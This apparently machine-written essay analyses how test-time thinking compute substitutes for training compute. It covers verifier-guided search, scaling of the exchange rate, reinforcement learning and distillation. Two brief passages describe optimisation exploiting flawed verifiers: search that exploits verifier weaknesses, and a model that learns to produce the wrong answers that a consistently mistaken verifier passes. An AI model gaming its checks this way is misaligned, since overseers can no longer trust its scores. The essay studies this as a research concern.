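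An extreme version of the experiment left out the trained generator altogether and let beam search choose among randomly proposed tokens:

| Source of proposed tokens | Search | Prompts with one object | Prompts with two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 79% | 32% |
| Trained generator | No | 97% | 48% |
| Trained generator | Yes | 100% | 81% |

Search alone gets surprisingly far, but it relies on a trained verifier and a trained network that turns tokens into images, so the training compute has moved to other parts of the system. The verifiers can also fail. Each of the eight that Gao, Rezaei and colleagues tried did best on its own measure of quality, and with enough compute, search began to exploit their weaknesses.

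### Do human deliberation and cheap checks predict the gains?

Recall without a search tool fits the idea that longer thinking helps on tasks where people also need to deliberate, since a person who has never learned a date won't find it by concentrating. But anyone with a reference book can easily check a date, so if longer thinking helps where answers are easy to check, the model must be able to do the checking itself. With search, GPT-5 mini could check its answers, and longer thinking helped.

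People spend hours on professional tasks like those in GDPval-AA and GDP.pdf, yet the highest effort settings added little to the scores or lowered them. The time people spend deliberating seems to be a poor predictor of the gain from longer thinking when the model can't tell a good result from a mediocre one. For images, the important factor is that the result is easy to check. Drawing a potted plant takes most people a while, but they can see at a glance whether a picture shows one.

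The image experiment also shows that the gain from longer thinking depends on more than the task. Both generators had the same prompts and verifiers, but beam search worked well only with the generator whose half-finished images the verifier could evaluate. An image generated in order resembles a chess game in this respect, since a program can evaluate a chess position long before the game ends. A mathematical solution has some of the same advantage if its steps can be checked separately.

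Long agentic tasks seem to fit the predictor best. The Decoder's report on AISI's study says that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would take. But longer tasks also tend to have more steps, so a model that uses 10 million tokens on a task with a hundred steps isn't necessarily making up for a lack of training.

Whether a task can be split into parts may predict its gains from longer thinking better than its length does. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the METR researcher joelbkr expects more tokens to help most with large software projects that can be broken down and with machine-learning experiments that benefit from many tries. joelbkr adds that METR doesn't yet know where the limits are.

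Any rule based only on the task also can't account for differences between models, such as those Ruiloba Portilla found between the two gpt-oss models. Sokoban is another exception to the rule, because search at test time added little in the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, even though people solve its puzzles slowly and a program can check a solution exactly.

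## Does the exchange keep its shape as models grow?

An exchange rate measured on small models is a poor guide to large ones unless the equal-performance curves are similar at both sizes. As models grow, it might take more thinking to replace a tenfold increase in training, and thinking might replace training over a wider or narrower range. The ceiling, the best score a model reaches however long it thinks, might also rise quickly or slowly with training compute.

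The span and the ceiling are linked. Suppose a model scores 40% without thinking and at most 60% with it, and ten times more training would add 20 points to the score without thinking. Thinking can then replace exactly one order of magnitude of training. If F is the score without thinking, C is the ceiling and each tenfold increase in training adds α points to F, then

span in training compute = (C − F) / α

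The span stays constant only if the ceiling rises as fast as the score without thinking. If the task sets the ceiling, at 100% or at perfect play, the gap between the two closes as models improve, and the span shrinks to zero.

### Span and scale, technique by technique

Villalobos and Atkinson examined this in 2023. Epoch AI reprints their table of the widest span for each technique, in orders of magnitude:

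| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute | Effect of larger scale on the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | None |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Drops to zero near perfect play |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | About 1 | About 1 | Grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, costly checks | 1 | 1.45 | None |
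| Chain of thought | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

An agent that plays perfectly without lookahead has nothing to gain from tree search. Jones's agents needed more compute to reach perfect play on larger boards, so an agent that no longer gains from search on a small board could still gain a lot from it on a larger one. Similarly, a language model that gains nothing from more thinking on easy questions may still gain from it on harder ones.

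For sampling when checking answers takes little compute, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute widens both spans by 0.75 orders of magnitude. By the formula above, this requires the ceiling to rise 1.75 times as fast as the score for a single attempt. The average exchange rate would also improve, from 6/3 = 2 to 6.75/3.75 = 1.8 after one order of magnitude and 9/6 = 1.5 after four. The rule breaks down when training compute is reduced far enough, since at four orders of magnitude less, the training span would be zero while the test-time span would still be three.

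Both sampling estimates rest mainly on AlphaCode, whose models cover about 2.6 orders of magnitude of training compute. The estimate that the span grows when answers are easy to check is therefore an extrapolation, and the estimate that it stays constant when they are hard to check seems to have no broader basis. The tree search figures come from Hex agents that use a few billion operations per move.

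The constant span for training on more text follows from the Chinchilla law. At the best model size, the law's two terms that shrink with scale always have the same ratio, so halving the model requires the same factor of extra text whatever its original size. This result is only as reliable as the law, which overestimated the benefit of extra text in the experiments by Sardana and colleagues.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to span two to three orders of magnitude of compute when answers aren't easy to check. The gains from pruning and from training on more text probably don't add together, since both work by shrinking the network, but training on more text should combine well with tree search.

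They left chain of thought blank because in 2023 a model either reasoned step by step or didn't, so there was no range to measure. Researchers can now vary the length of the reasoning by adjusting a model's reasoning effort.

### Do larger models gain more from each token?

Larger models often seem to gain more from extra thinking on hard tasks. On SciCode, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as many points per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one. In tests by Sadhukhan and colleagues, only the two largest Qwen3 models benefited from more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. But the smaller gpt-oss model gained more on tau2-bench, and the strongest chess engines gain the least from each doubling of thinking compute.

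Measuring performance in percentages could produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose a doubling of thinking adds 72 Elo to every model, as it did on average for o1. A model that solves 10% of a test would rise to 14%, one at 50% to 60%, and one at 90% to 93%. Models closer to 50% gain more points, and that is usually the larger model on a hard test and the smaller model on an easy one. This could explain the whole difference on SciCode only if the smaller model solved about 5% of the problems when the larger one solved half, which seems unlikely for two models from the same family.

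A better test would hold pretraining fixed and see how much scores still change. Figures recently published by developers make a rough version possible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%.

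OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower this number, and Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must therefore come from later training, from thinking, or from both:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
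| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |

The first pair comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and the others come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores are on an Anthropic index that combines many tests, whose settings varied between models.

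Researchers at METR hypothesize that models differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Improvement in this skill could raise benchmark results while the loss barely changes. If the hypothesis is right, the gain per token has been rising for reasons other than pretraining compute, and the exchange rate between pretraining and thinking has been falling.

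Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement didn't require better pretraining.

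The analysis can't show whether stronger base models gain more. Ivanov's formula adds an effect of loss to an effect of release date, which assumes that a year of better methods helps every model equally. The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), so any interaction between the two effects is probably not enormous, but 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking.

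### Long chains cost more than 2N per token

Even if each token helped equally, later tokens would take more compute, because the model has to relate them to more text. In a standard transformer of width d, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) gives a simple result for an answer of L tokens:

operations ≈ 2N × L × (1 + L / 12d)

Attention takes as much compute as everything else when L reaches 12d, which is about 25,000 tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier (d = 2,048) and 61,000 for the 10-billion-parameter one (d = 5,120). The table shows how much the 2N rule underestimates compute, and how many orders of magnitude of compute an extra order of magnitude of tokens takes at that length, if the trend there continued:

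| Tokens in the answer | Multiple of the 2N estimate, 1B / 10B | Orders of magnitude of compute per order of tokens, 1B / 10B |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| 60,000 | 3.4 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 25 / 11 | 2.0 / 1.9 |

An equal-performance curve that is straight in tokens therefore bends when we measure it in operations. For models of the same size, a rate of 1.2 in tokens stays near 1.2 for short chains but approaches 2.4 for very long ones. Larger models are wider, so this rise happens at longer chain lengths. Designs with attention that needs fewer operations delay it further.

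Memory traffic favours large models even more. In the figures from Sadhukhan and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 53 times as many parameters as the smallest one, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large. If each parameter takes two bytes and a chip serves one user, the large model reads about 23 times as much data as the small one over a 32,000-token answer. A chip serving many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them but needs a separate cache for each, so the ratio falls towards 2.3 and using a small model for long reasoning saves little memory traffic.

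### Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling?

Much of the improvement at equal loss comes from reinforcement learning, which could raise the best performance a model can reach or just help it reach the same performance with less thinking. Researchers debated which of these it does in 2025, mainly over the finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models can match their trained versions given enough attempts.

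An invented example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. On each of ten problems, a base model gives the right answer 5% of the time, one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. After reinforcement learning, it is right 80% of the time on eight of the problems and never on the other two:

| How the answer is chosen | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
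| One attempt | 5% | 64% |
| Exact checker, 20 attempts | 64% | 80% |
| Exact checker, 100 attempts | 99% | 80% |
| Majority vote, unlimited attempts | 0% | 80% |

With an exact checker, 20 attempts from the base model fully replace the reinforcement learning, and training lowers the highest success rate that more attempts can reach from 100% to 80%. With voting, the same training raises that limit from 0% to 80%. Someone who needs a proof that Lean accepts and someone who wants advice could reasonably disagree about whether training gave this model any new ability.

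The coverage results are also open to challenge. A limited number of failed attempts can't prove that the trained model never solves a problem. Lucky guesses may also inflate the base model's coverage, since its advantage appears where the number of guesses is largest.

Coverage experiments also measure many separate attempts, so they don't show how much one long chain of reasoning can achieve. Ord's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model suggests that reinforcement learning raises that limit, and Epoch AI's view that some tasks are out of reach without more such training implies the same. Neither contradicts the coverage results, because a base model might still match the long chain if it had a huge number of short attempts and an exact checker.

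### Newer methods make training compute worth more

Better algorithms and data make it hard to isolate the effect of scale on the exchange by comparing successive generations of models, because the same number of training operations produces a stronger model in a newer generation. Suppose this progress multiplies effective training compute by g each year. A tenfold difference in compute between two models released t years apart then has the effect of 1 ± t × log₁₀ g orders of magnitude, with a minus sign if the model trained with less compute is the newer one. The measured exchange rate is off by the same factor.

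Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and that changing some statistical assumptions can shift estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a range from 16 to 60. If the true rate is the 1.18 of Hex, a one-year difference in age has this effect:

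| Yearly progress (g) | Measured rate, less trained model newer | Measured rate, less trained model older |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 0 | 2.4 |
| 60× | −0.9 | 3.3 |

A rate of zero means that the newer model matches the other with a tenth of the training compute and no extra thinking. Even a small difference in age changes the estimated rate. If the less trained models in the GPQA Diamond comparison by Ruiloba Portilla were three months newer on average and g is 10, the likely rate of 0.7 to 1 in operations would become 0.9 to 1.3, a range that includes the Hex rate.

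Algorithmic progress may also change the shape of the curves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. It also found that the advantage of transformers grows with training compute, so small models have benefited much less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design is worth a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Five orders of magnitude of training compute would then have the effect that 5.6 had under the old design. If thinking were no more useful than before, the average exchange rate over this range would rise by 11%.

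OpenAI's loss figures show how hard it is for outsiders to separate these effects. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't establish that each unit of pretraining compute suddenly became more valuable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and calls this possible but doubtful.

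The arrival of reasoning models makes comparisons across 2024 especially difficult. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that longer inference, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all appeared within a few months. But they didn't appear at every company at the same time. According to a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The comment suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may explain both changes. If so, a comparison between the two companies in early 2025 might have mixed models from before and after the change.

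Comparing checkpoints from one training run, as Jones and Essential AI did, avoids most of these problems. No one has yet published such an experiment with long reasoning on a frontier model.

### Turning thinking back into training

AlphaZero is designed to shift compute from thinking to training, by teaching its network to imitate its own searches. Search can still help a network trained this way, as it added 2,130 Elo to AlphaGo Zero's trained network.

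Developers can do something similar with language models by collecting the results of long thinking and training on them. If they keep only the final answers, the model learns to reach them without the long chain, as AlphaZero does. The small verifier that imitates Weaver's scores is closer to this case. Training on whole chains, as was done with the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning samples, teaches a model to reason at length. This raises the best performance it can reach but doesn't shorten its thinking.

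OpenAI's models provide indirect evidence that reinforcement learning can also reduce how much thinking a model needs. Ord's estimates imply that o1 needed roughly nine times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that both models were built on GPT-4o, so the saving would come from later training rather than a better base model.

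Simple arithmetic shows when this pays off. Suppose long thinking takes m times the compute of a short answer, and a model can learn to give equally good short answers. By the usual rules, training on an answer takes three times as much compute as generating it. Each training example therefore takes m + 3 units of compute, and each later answer saves m − 1, so

answers needed to break even = examples × (m + 3) / (m − 1)

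With m = 16, a set of 800,000 examples saves as much compute as it took after about a million answers. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but someone with a single hard problem is better off using thinking compute.

Compute used in this way is easy to overlook. Ord separates inference that improves a deployed model's answers from inference that developers use inside a training programme. Counting only a student model's final training run leaves out the thinking compute its teacher used. Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. If some of that data came from models reasoning at length, part of the apparent progress came from earlier models' thinking compute.

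The loop also needs a reliable judge. Take the earlier verifier that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model that is right 1% of the time learns to reproduce exactly the answers that pass, its accuracy rises to 17%. What happens in the next round depends on the verifier's errors:

| Round of training | Errors vary from check to check | The same wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
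| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

If the verifier's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20. If the verifier always makes the same mistakes, the model learns to produce the wrong answers that pass, and further rounds don't help. Incomplete unit tests have this problem, and learned reward models probably do to a large extent. In Hex, the rules always determine the winner correctly, so AlphaZero can repeat its loop until it plays perfectly.
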